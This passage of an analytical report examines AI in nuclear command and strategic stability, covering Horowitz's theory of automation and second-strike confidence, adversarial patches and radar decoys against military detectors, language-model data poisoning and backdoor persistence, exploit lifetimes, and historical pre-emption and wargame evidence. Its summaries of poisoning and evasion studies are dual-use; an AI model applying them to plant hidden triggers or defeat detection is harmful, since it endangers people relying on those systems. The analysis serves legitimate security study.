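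This is a serious problem for anyone who also accepts Geist's argument. If AI makes it easy to fill an enemy's sensors with false targets, launchers become safer but automated launch systems become easier to trick. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports using AI to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

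A defender of automated retaliation could reply that a good system would react only to nuclear explosions, require several kinds of evidence and leave the last step to a person. These safeguards would remove many of the ways to trigger it by mistake. They would also make retaliation less certain, because the person might refuse and an enemy would have one more link to attack.

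## The view that confidence in retaliation matters more than AI

Automated retaliation appeals most to a government that doubts it could retaliate without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues that a state sure of its second-strike capability has little reason to accept risky uses of AI in its nuclear forces. In his view, a state that feels insecure may let software handle warning or even response, and a crisis could then escalate faster than people can follow. If he is right, the danger depends less on the software than on how confident the state was in its ability to retaliate before adopting it.

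### Why a secure state can refuse

Horowitz argues that armed forces ordinarily test their equipment and want full control over their most destructive weapons, and that leaders dislike giving up choices in advance. Governments would therefore normally reject a machine that might launch by mistake, unless they feared that an enemy could destroy their leaders or weapons before anyone could retaliate.

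He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Let r be a state's estimate of the chance that it could retaliate after an attack. Automation can raise that chance to 1 at most, so it adds no more than 1 − r. Let b be the value the state puts on moving from no chance of retaliation to certainty, a the chance it sees of a disastrous accident with the automated system, and c the cost of that accident. The state automates if:

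b(1 − r) > ac

Suppose b is 10, c is 100 and a is 5%. The right-hand side is then 5, so a state would automate only if its r were below 0.5. A state that is 95% sure it could retaliate would gain 0.5 by automating but take on an expected loss of 5.

Horowitz notes that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. Either would raise r in the formula. A treaty that cut a small arsenal could therefore make automation more tempting, unless it also made the remaining weapons harder to destroy.

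### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

The accident risk in the formula is the state's own estimate, which may be far from the true risk. Horowitz expects the gap between the two to pass through three stages, which he adapts from the "hype cycle", a model from business in which excitement about a new technology gives way to disappointment and then to productive use.

In the first stage, people think the technology works better than it does. Suppose the true accident risk is 5% but officials believe it is 1%. The right-hand side of the formula falls from 5 to 1, and any state with r below 0.9 automates. That includes a fairly secure state with an r of 0.8, which would not automate if it knew the true risk.

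Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which the technology improves but people trust it too little. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when Union generals kept familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. If officials believed the accident risk was 10%, even a state with no hope of retaliating would gain nothing by automating.

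In the last stage, which he calls calibration, experience brings beliefs into line with what the technology can do.

Horowitz considers overconfidence the most dangerous stage for two reasons. First, a military may trust a warning algorithm too much and remove the officers who would have questioned it, or it may keep them but automation bias may lead them to accept a false alarm. Second, leaders may believe that AI has given them a surveillance advantage and take chances in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

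Another reason to expect this order is that ignoring a good new tool usually leaves a military no worse off than before, while trusting a bad one adds a new way to fail. This stops being true once the military has dismantled its older system, because distrusting the new tool then leaves it with nothing to rely on.

The stages do not follow a fixed schedule. Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype, and that an early accident can set adoption back. People in the same military may also be at different stages, since those who know a little about AI tend to be more overconfident than those who know a lot. He sees some value in a small trust gap, because slight suspicion of a good missile-warning system guards against blind trust.

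### Regime type and the pace of progress

Autocrats often fear their own officers. Horowitz argues that this could draw them towards AI, because software won't refuse a launch order out of secret opposition to the regime, and because using it reduces the number of people between the ruler and the weapons. The same desire for control could make an autocrat reluctant to let a machine decide anything. Horowitz thinks distrust of people may outweigh this reluctance over time.

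An autocrat could satisfy both wishes by using software to send orders directly to launch crews while keeping the decision to himself. Regime type therefore seems to predict short chains of command better than it predicts machines that launch by themselves. But a short chain is also risky, because it leaves fewer people to notice a false alarm.

The pace of technical progress matters because the danger is greatest when an algorithm is good enough for a military to field but still unreliable. If progress is slow, Horowitz expects militaries to decide that the systems aren't ready. If it is fast, the systems may become reliable before many accidents happen. However, he accepts that fast progress would also make launchers and submarines easier to find. Advances that make warning software safer could therefore also make those forces easier to destroy.

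### What states have done, and what Horowitz infers

In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that a human would remain "in the loop" for informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Horowitz infers that confidence in American retaliatory forces may be one reason for this caution.

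Despite its caution, the United States hasn't kept AI out of its nuclear forces altogether. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, lists signs of AI in diagnostics, maintenance planning and stockpile management. These support tasks don't contradict the theory, which is about dangerous uses. The United States also publishes far more than China or India, so a count of known projects would make it look like the heaviest user even if it isn't.

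The evidence on Russia includes President Putin's announcement of the Poseidon nuclear drone and Russian speculation about uncrewed bombers. Horowitz infers that Russia is interested in such weapons because it is weaker than the United States in conventional forces and might rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That isn't quite the same as doubting its ability to retaliate. Evidence from McDonnell and colleagues fits his theory better, because they trace the Russian military's work on AI partly to its General Staff's concern that improving American capabilities will make Russian retaliatory forces more vulnerable. They also find that Russian military writers are well aware of the hype around AI and insist on keeping humans involved in nuclear operations.

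Horowitz suggests only that automation might appeal more to nuclear powers that feel very exposed, naming North Korea and, more hesitantly, Pakistan. Pakistan's command does face the kind of pressure Horowitz has in mind. Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, describes a system that must cope with sudden shifts from peace to crisis to war, and with growing cyber threats. But Sahar Khan (2026), an independent analyst, finds that AI is not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia, although it is spreading quickly through Indian and Pakistani conventional forces. Pakistan has also publicly supported human control over nuclear use.

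An article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes Pakistan's effort to protect its ability to retaliate by building a nuclear triad, meaning nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. An insecure state can spend money on submarines instead of automation, or it can do both.

The case about North Korea rests almost entirely on inference. The Arms Control Association lists statements supporting human control from seven nuclear-armed states but none from North Korea or Israel. The lack of a statement doesn't show that either country has automated anything. The seven statements are also weak evidence, because the governments have not agreed on what human control requires. A president who makes the final decision using a warning produced entirely by software would arguably satisfy most of these statements.

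China's position is harder to classify. It joined the United States in affirming human control over nuclear use in 2024, but Saalman notes that its November 2025 white paper refers more loosely to human control of "relevant weapon systems". She also describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that comes close to Horowitz's view. The report argued that instability caused by AI could be solved, since a state could strengthen its silos to preserve its ability to retaliate.

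### Familiar weaknesses with larger consequences

Horowitz's theory explains why a state might take risks with AI. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that these risks are less new than they seem because military AI has the same kinds of weakness as other digital systems. Attackers can corrupt data, steal software, jam sensors or cut cables. The consequences grow as forces depend more on AI for surveillance and decisions. An attack on software used to schedule repairs is a nuisance, but the same attack on software used to track the enemy could leave commanders unable to locate enemy forces in a crisis.

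The experts Kunertova consulted expected adversaries to blind sensors, flood models with confusing data, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. They judged people to be the most vulnerable part of the system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing hardware, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise.

Kunertova also concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. At a closed workshop in Washington, experts considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses, from diplomacy to a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered the nuclear option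 the least likely and most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory. They cared about the target, the damage and the casualties, regardless of whether AI had guided the drones.

This is useful evidence against the idea that AI weapons are escalatory simply because they use AI. It is much weaker evidence about use-or-lose pressure, because the participants were choosing a response on behalf of an alliance whose nuclear forces were not under attack. Experts in a seminar room may also be calmer than leaders in a war. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. She also warns that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misjudgement, and that an attack on AI systems a force can't operate without may provoke a stronger response than an ordinary cyberattack would.

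### When AI undermines confidence

The main weakness of Horowitz's argument is that AI can change a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, which is supposed to explain how the state uses AI. Suppose a state is 95% sure it could retaliate and believes automation carries a 1% accident risk. In the formula above, it gains 0.5 from automating but loses 1 from the accident risk, so it refuses. If it then learns that a rival is using AI to search for its submarines and its confidence drops to 80%, the gain rises to 2 and it automates, even though its own software has not changed.

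Horowitz partly anticipates this by referring to the confidence states have beforehand, and he accepts that AI-enabled search could reduce that confidence. Confidence is therefore a useful guide to which states will be tempted first, but we can't conclude that it matters more than AI if AI helps determine it.

Hype alone could have the same effect. In one of Kunertova's future scenarios, AI gives no country a decisive military advantage, but leaders believe it does. Nuclear powers then see better surveillance as a threat to their second strike and wrongly suspect that routine exercises are cover for an attack. Here one country's overconfidence in its own AI frightens another into accepting risks.

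Leaders would struggle to correct such beliefs. McDonnell and colleagues argue that AI changes the military balance and makes it harder to measure, since outsiders can't assess software as easily as they can count tanks. A government might therefore feel secure when it isn't, and see no reason to strengthen its forces until a crisis reveals the problem. It might also automate unnecessarily because it wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable.

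An insecure state could also become more dangerous without adopting any AI. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that states left behind in AI might arrange their forces so that lower-level commanders have little choice but to use nuclear weapons if attacked. This form of pre-delegation would raise the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, but it might also make rivals more cautious if they understood it.

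Horowitz may also overestimate military caution. Militaries want reliable systems but have often fielded flawed ones. One of his own examples is the American Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces in 2003 after its users relied too heavily on it to tell friend from foe. Military networks also contain well-known security flaws. Horowitz replies that such a network works well until someone hacks it, whereas a model can also fail without being attacked if its training data are inadequate. He expects this to make commanders more reluctant to rely on AI. But if Kunertova is right that AI weaknesses are much like existing cyber weaknesses, commanders may tolerate them too, especially when the system performs well in tests.

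### What would count against the prediction

Horowitz calls the link between insecurity and automation an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. The strongest evidence against him would be a secure state taking the risks he expects of insecure ones. If the United States let software classify an incoming attack with no independent human check, while its leaders still trusted their submarines to survive, confidence in retaliation would have failed to produce restraint. Using AI for a low-risk task, such as scheduling bomber maintenance, wouldn't count as evidence against him.

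The prediction would also be weaker if Pakistan and North Korea remained unsure of their forces for years but kept people in charge of warning and launch. China could be another test as it modernizes its nuclear forces. If its leaders became more confident of retaliating and still gave AI a larger role in nuclear warning, there would have to be another motive. McDonnell and colleagues suggest the wish not to fall behind other countries. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence body, claims that military AI systems are getting faster in all nine nuclear-armed states. If that is true, secure and insecure states may be responding to the same competition, although faster systems aren't necessarily riskier.

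The claim about stages needs a separate test. If the worst failures came from systems that operators had used for years and understood well, overconfidence in new technology would not explain them well. Complex systems can fail in ways that no amount of experience reveals. Horowitz acknowledges that anyone who thinks luck prevented accidental nuclear war will see AI as risky at every stage.

These tests work only if researchers can measure a state's confidence separately from its use of AI. Otherwise they could label every state that automates as insecure and every other state as secure, and no evidence could disprove the theory. Internal military writing is one possible measure of confidence, which is why the Russian evidence is valuable. Outsiders have almost nothing comparable for North Korea.

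## How easily military machine learning can be fooled, and how long a flaw lasts

Outsiders can attack machine-learning models like those that armed forces use and measure how often the attacks work, though they can learn little about how secure a nuclear state feels. All the views described so far depend partly on that success rate. If models are easy to fool, an AI-dependent force has more to lose from being attacked first, and a hidden launcher is safer from AI search. How long an attack keeps working also matters, because an attacker whose method will work for years has little reason to hurry in a crisis.

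### How an attack on a model works

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. An attacker with a complete copy of an image model can calculate how each small change to a picture would alter the output. The attacker keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence that the picture shows a tank, and repeats this thousands of times. An attacker who can see only the model's outputs has to try many changes and observe the results. An attacker with no access has to practise on a substitute model.

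Such weaknesses are hard to remove because they come from the way models learn. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, gives the example of a model that learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Anyone can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Developers can train the model to ignore snow, but snow was often a useful clue, so the model may then make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Developers of a targeting model face the same trade-off, and must choose before they know how hard an enemy will try to deceive it.

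Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker can use it to plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

The best-known early results come from antivirus software. In the 2019 bypass mentioned earlier, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that a model sold by Cylance strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. According to Hoffman, they attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, and the model let 84% of them through. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and claimed to have fixed it soon afterwards. Hoffman also describes a poisoning experiment in which researchers tampered with 1% of a model's training data. Malicious files carrying their hidden mark then got past the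 model 97% of the time. A foreign military would struggle to get that kind of access to the training data.

Defences against adversarial inputs have a poor record. In 2020 researchers beat 13 published defences, even though the inventors of each had tested it against repeated attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded to this kind of failure with a programme named Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which looked for defences that would work against broad classes of attack rather than a single known one. A later programme, SABER, aims to build teams that attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Success rates from such tests would be more useful than anything in the open literature, but militaries have good reason to keep them secret.

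### Hiding vehicles and aircraft from above

Some of the highest recent success rates come from edited images. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors, models that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The researchers could see the detectors' answers but not their inner workings. They used software to place four coloured squares on each aircraft in 100 overhead images and adjust the squares to make the detector miss the aircraft. The detectors missed 71–95% of the 407 aircraft, depending on the detector and the version of the attack, compared with fewer than 5% without the squares.

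The software could keep adjusting the squares on the same picture that the detector would analyse, but a ground crew can't do this with a satellite photograph that hasn't been taken yet. Guo and colleagues also stuck coloured paper on four model aircraft under a fixed camera, and the detector missed all four. Four aircraft is a tiny sample, and a fixed camera removes the changes of angle and distance that make the problem hard.

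A simulation in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) suggests how much it helps an attacker to know the picture in advance. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image as vehicle, road and so on. Printable decals designed separately for each of 24 overhead pictures succeeded on all 24. A single decal designed to work on any picture succeeded on 42% of the same 24, and on only 13% of about 1,800 usable pictures from many heights and angles.

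From almost directly overhead, the decal worked 69% of the time at heights of 19–30 metres but only 4% at 50–63 metres, because fine patterns blur as the camera moves away. Detectors were much harder to fool than the segmentation model. Against the four that Shrestha and colleagues tested, the decal never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. None of the 21 attempts at simulated heights of 19–63 metres succeeded, though one at closer range did. If the true success rate at those heights were 13%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate a little below that. They warn against using the 13% as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

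Tests with real vehicles have produced conflicting results. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the California desert with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They designed printed patches to fool four versions of a detector, using full knowledge of those versions, and tried each patch on all four. After 22 videos, they called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". However, they judged some of the results by eye, and none of their models was the best available.

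In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report more success with an attack that also assumed full knowledge of the detector. The field data cover three cars with printed patches on or around them, filmed in more than 7,000 frames from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The patches cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. These figures may come from a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, which Woo and Lee credit for their table of outdoor results.

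A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the car. Suppose a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.3. It will miss the car if a patch cuts the score to 20% of normal, or 0.18, but still find it if the patch cuts the score to only 75%, or about 0.68. Camera height may explain part of the disagreement with the desert test, because the Jeep was two or three times as far from the camera.

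Laboratory rankings of these attacks may not hold outdoors either. Woo and Lee lowered the detector's confidence most in edited images with strips placed around a car, but outdoors a patch on the roof generally worked better. In edited images, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. Armies, which already know how to cover their vehicles, might therefore get much of the benefit just by doing that.

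Satellites are much further away than any of these cameras. Woo and Lee's roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, it would fill roughly four pixels by three, too few to show a detailed pattern. Large blocks of colour on a large aircraft should show up better.

Some attacks also work on models the attacker has never seen. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns designed against known detectors that cut the accuracy of unfamiliar ones by at least 47%. The physical test, which used patterns projected onto scale models and photographed with a phone, measured a drop in detector confidence.

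Anyone hunting mobile missiles at night or through cloud would need radar, which printed colours don't affect. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack using metal corner reflectors, which send radar signals strongly back towards their source. The attacker knew everything about the recognition model but didn't know the radar's viewing angle. Four reflectors on and around a target fooled the model 69.1% of the time. People find radar images hard to read, so an analyst might not notice anything odd. But Lemeire and colleagues say no one has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar.

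On this evidence, a commander who started a war expecting a printed pattern to blind the enemy's drones would be taking a large risk. The evidence also gives a state less reason to rely on patterns alone to hide its launchers. It applies much less to good physical decoys.

### Poisoning language models

Hidden triggers may suit a planned attack better, because the attacker does the hard work in advance. Most of the recent research on them is about language models, which armed forces now use to sort intelligence and propose targets.

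Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They assumed an attacker who could add documents to the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A developer therefore can't count on a huge dataset to dilute the poison.

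Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker, however. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant triggers in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the initial training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. At 0.1%, it worked on 20% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

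An attacker who reaches the later stages of training needs to tamper with much less data. In an experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tampering with 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. That 2% was about 90 of the 24,500 examples in that stage of training.

Access is therefore the main obstacle. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a company trains a commercial model on it, but a military's own training data are probably much harder to reach. The attacker also has to deliver the trigger on the right day. Suppose a poisoned model leaves a certain missile unit out of its summaries whenever a report contains an unusual phrase. The attacker would have to get that phrase into the enemy's intelligence reports, and an analyst who read the original reports would still see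 the unit.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate for single attempts can mislead, because an attacker may get many tries. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of getting through at least once. The chance is 1% with one attempt, about 10% with ten, and about 50% with 69.

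The attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the detector has a weakness the attacker knows how to use. If it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of working overall. But the chance that at least one of 500 attempts works is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can.

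Hackers can often make hundreds of attempts, but an army gets far fewer chances against an enemy's weapon. If an attempt fails on the battlefield, the army may lose a vehicle and its crew. It may also reveal the trick to the enemy, who can then train against it.

Battlefield attempts to fool a model are also hard to learn from. An attacker probing an antivirus product finds out every time whether the attempt worked. But if a drone flies over a tank carrying an adversarial patch and doesn't attack, the crew can't tell whether the patch fooled the drone's software or the drone was looking for something else.

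Taking repeated pictures can help the side using the detector. A drone circling a vehicle may take hundreds of pictures, and the detector needs to recognise the vehicle in only one or a few of them. If a patch hides the vehicle in 90% of pictures and the results are independent, it hides the vehicle in all of 20 pictures only about 12% of the time. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring pictures look alike, but the drone could lower it by changing its height or angle.

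An attacker planning an opening strike would want to fool many systems at once, at a chosen moment. That is much harder than getting one malicious file past an antivirus program in 500 tries. A hidden trigger shared by those systems might make it possible, but the attacker could hardly test it on the enemy's real systems without revealing it.

### How long an attack on a model keeps working

In the expiring-exploit model, the value of waiting depends on the chance that an attack will still work later. A software patch normally ends an exploit on every machine that receives it, but retraining a machine learning model is less certain to remove a weakness, and the developers may not know whether the weakness is gone until someone attacks the model again.

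A model retrained on mostly the same data may well learn the same misleading patterns. Hoffman notes that an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. The size of this effect varies widely. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal to fool one segmentation model, and it succeeded 15 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal. Against a second model with a partly shared design, its advantage fell to 3 points. A decal designed to fool the second model had an advantage of about 6 points against both. These experiments compare different models rather than older and newer versions of the same one, so they give only a rough idea of what retraining would do.

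Hidden triggers seem to survive some retraining. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger weakened slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes triggers that still worked at high rates after further training on other data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that no one currently knows how to remove such behaviour effectively from deployed models.

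Retraining from scratch is more drastic, but it won't help if the poisoned examples are still in the dataset. Developers can filter the data first, and the survey reports that filtering for quality can remove most of the poisoned examples. But if 250 documents are enough to plant a trigger, filtering out most of a much larger number may still leave enough.

Suppose a military retrains a targeting model every three months, and each retraining has a 30% chance of breaking a particular attack on the model. The attack has about a 24% chance of surviving a year. Over two ordinary weeks the chance is about 95%, because the military probably won't retrain the model in that time. If a crisis prompts it to retrain at once, the chance falls to 70%. The attacker may not find out whether the model was retrained. He could go to war relying on an attack that stopped working last week, or hold back one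 that still works.

A model that protects a computer network needs frequent updates because normal traffic keeps changing, but a model inside a missile may stay the same for years if every change requires new safety tests. A method of fooling the missile's model could therefore keep working much longer than one used against the network's model, even if the network is attacked far more often.

### AI that finds software flaws

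Models run on ordinary software, so an attacker may not need to fool the model. He could break into the computer that runs it, change its outputs, or steal a copy to study. Flaws in that software have often lasted for years. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws and estimated that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

AI can now speed up both finding and repairing software flaws. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, competing systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. AI systems in 2026 are more capable, and they help attackers as well as defenders.

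If AI made the discovery and repair of flaws ten times faster, the average life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months. A state could no longer expect to keep an exploit in reserve for the next decade. But the exploit would still have about a 95% chance of surviving an ordinary two weeks, so a short delay in using it would remain fairly safe.

As with retraining, a crisis could speed up the repair of software flaws. If a frightened government used AI to search all its military software for them, an attacker could lose several exploits within days. The attacker would have less reason to use them before they were lost if its own AI could find replacements just as quickly. The pressure to strike early is probably greatest when the defender has the faster tools and the attacker depends on a few exploits that took years to prepare.

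Repairs also have to reach the affected machines. An office computer can install one overnight, but a warship at sea may have to wait until engineers have checked that the change doesn't disable something else. Publishing a repair can put machines that don't yet have it at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster too. Exploits may therefore become short-lived on well-run networks but remain useful for years against weapons that are difficult to update.

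AI will probably do less to shorten the time that flaws in models last, because developers who use AI to find an input that fools a model still have to retrain the model.

### What secrecy hides

Published experiments mostly attack models that anyone can download, trained on public images or text. Outsiders don't know which models a military uses, what data it trained them on or how often it retrains them. They usually can't find out whether a military system compares camera images with radar, or whether an analyst checks the result before anyone fires. Any of these factors could make attacks succeed far less often against a military system than in published experiments.

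The published rates could also be too low, because an intelligence service might steal the exact model and spend years preparing one attack, with better equipment than a university has. It would not publish the result. A military that found a serious weakness in its own model would also keep it secret, so outsiders can't treat the lack of known battlefield failures as evidence that the models are robust.

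To estimate the chance that an attack on a model would work today, even the governments involved would need information that they are hiding from each other. The model's owner may know how often it fails in tests but not whether an enemy has copied it. An enemy with a stolen copy may know how well its attack worked on that copy, without knowing whether the owner has since retrained the original.

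## Whether leaders act early when they fear losing a capability

Leaders in a crisis would not know how fragile their AI systems were, so much would depend on how they respond to fear and uncertainty. The evidence comes from past wars, games in which people play national leaders in a crisis, and real cyberattacks. Most of it suggests that leaders are less inclined to attack out of fear than pessimists expect. They seem more willing to act when they think they can disable the other side.

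### How often fear of attack starts a war

The political scientist Dan Reiter counted pre-emptive wars in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He called a war pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found only three among the 67 wars between states that a standard dataset lists from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. His definition leaves out preventive attacks such as Japan's in 1941.

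The three wars have less in common than their shared label suggests. Only those of 1914 and 1967 involved a large military advantage for whoever struck first. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so its plan lost value with every day that Russia called up troops. This was a fairly clear case of use-or-lose pressure, though historians still argue about how much ambition lay behind the fear. In October 1950 China sent troops into Korea as American-led forces approached its border. Mao Zedong feared that the Americans would attack China sooner or later, but he was not at risk of losing a particular weapon or the chance to strike first.

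### Exposed air forces in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people away from their jobs that the country couldn't wait long. Egypt's aircraft stood in the open at bases that Israel had studied closely. Israel's smaller air force depended on a few airfields that an Egyptian raid could have crippled. On 5 June Israel sent almost all its combat aircraft against Egypt, keeping about a dozen fighters at home, and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in about three hours.

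Few cases show more clearly than the 1967 Arab-Israeli war that a side can gain by striking exposed forces first. It is less clear whether Israel expected an imminent attack. Egyptian commanders had planned an air attack for late May, but President Nasser cancelled it. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's chief of staff, later said he didn't believe Nasser had wanted war. Before the war, President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that American intelligence expected Israel to win easily even if Egypt attacked.

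Ellsberg's formula shows why Israel might have attacked anyway. Suppose Israel valued a peaceful outcome at 0, striking first at −30 and being struck first at −60. Striking first would then make sense only if Israel thought an Egyptian attack was at least 50% likely. But waiting meant a closed strait and a stalled economy. If that lowered the value of peace to −20, the threshold would fall to 10/40, or 25%. The pressure to strike therefore came from the harm of waiting as well as the air forces' exposure.

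Egypt's air force was more exposed than Israel's, and by Egyptian accounts Nasser told his commanders on 2 June that he expected an Israeli attack within days. His air force chief wanted to strike first, but Nasser refused, apparently because he feared that starting the war would bring in the United States. Israel then attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft. In this case, the vulnerability of Egypt's air force did more to encourage Israel to attack than to push Egypt into striking first.

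Israel made a similar choice six years later. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff asked to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she expected to need American help and thought Israel might not get it if it seemed to have started the war. This fits Reiter's argument that the political damage from looking like the aggressor can outweigh the military advantage of striking first. That advantage was also smaller than in 1967, because Egypt had since built concrete shelters for its aircraft.

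### What the count leaves out

Three cases are too few to show what makes pre-emption likely. Reiter's figure is also only the share of wars that were pre-emptive, whereas a government would want to know how often frightened states with exposed forces attack. That rate is unknown because there is no agreed list of crises in which states were in this position. If there were ten such crises between 1816 and 1980, three wars would mean that 30% ended in pre-emption, but if there were a hundred, the figure would be 3%.

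Pre-emptive war may be rare partly because leaders try to avoid situations where they would feel pressure to strike early. Its rarity therefore doesn't show that they would hold back under that pressure. A government that sees its forces becoming exposed can disperse them, build shelters, or back down before the crisis gets that far. These measures would work less well against a weakness that nobody has noticed, such as a poisoned AI model.

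Leaders have sometimes let an advantage expire. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union while it held that advantage. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in a US Defense Department archive, the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers knew that bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba would become more dangerous as crews made them ready to fire. Kennedy chose a blockade, even though it gave the crews more time to finish.

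No count of past wars includes a nuclear exchange, since only one side had nuclear weapons in 1945. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an article on nuclear wargames, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan on the lack of any data since then about how events would unfold after a state used nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear pre-emption is only somewhat reassuring. If there had been ten crises serious enough to make a leader consider a nuclear first strike, and the chance of one were 26% each time, there would still be about a 5% chance that all ten passed without one.

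### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Wargames can put people in situations that haven't occurred. The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes closest to testing use-or-lose pressure. The researchers ran 115 games with 580 players, in teams of four to six that each acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16% claimed nuclear expertise.

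Most teams played two scenarios. In the first, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up an uprising in a disputed border region, takes control of the region and mentions "the nuclear option". In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them pre-emptively.

Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team held a cyber exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command and control, and whether it learned that the neighbour had one against its own. The instructions described both exploits in nearly the same words, as very likely to work and able to stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with an exploit did not know how long their access would last, and vulnerable teams did not know how to fix the flaw.

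The vulnerable teams were not the most dangerous. They should have been, especially those with no exploit of their own, if fear of losing a capability drives people to attack.

| What the team had | On nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
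| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half the rate above | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |

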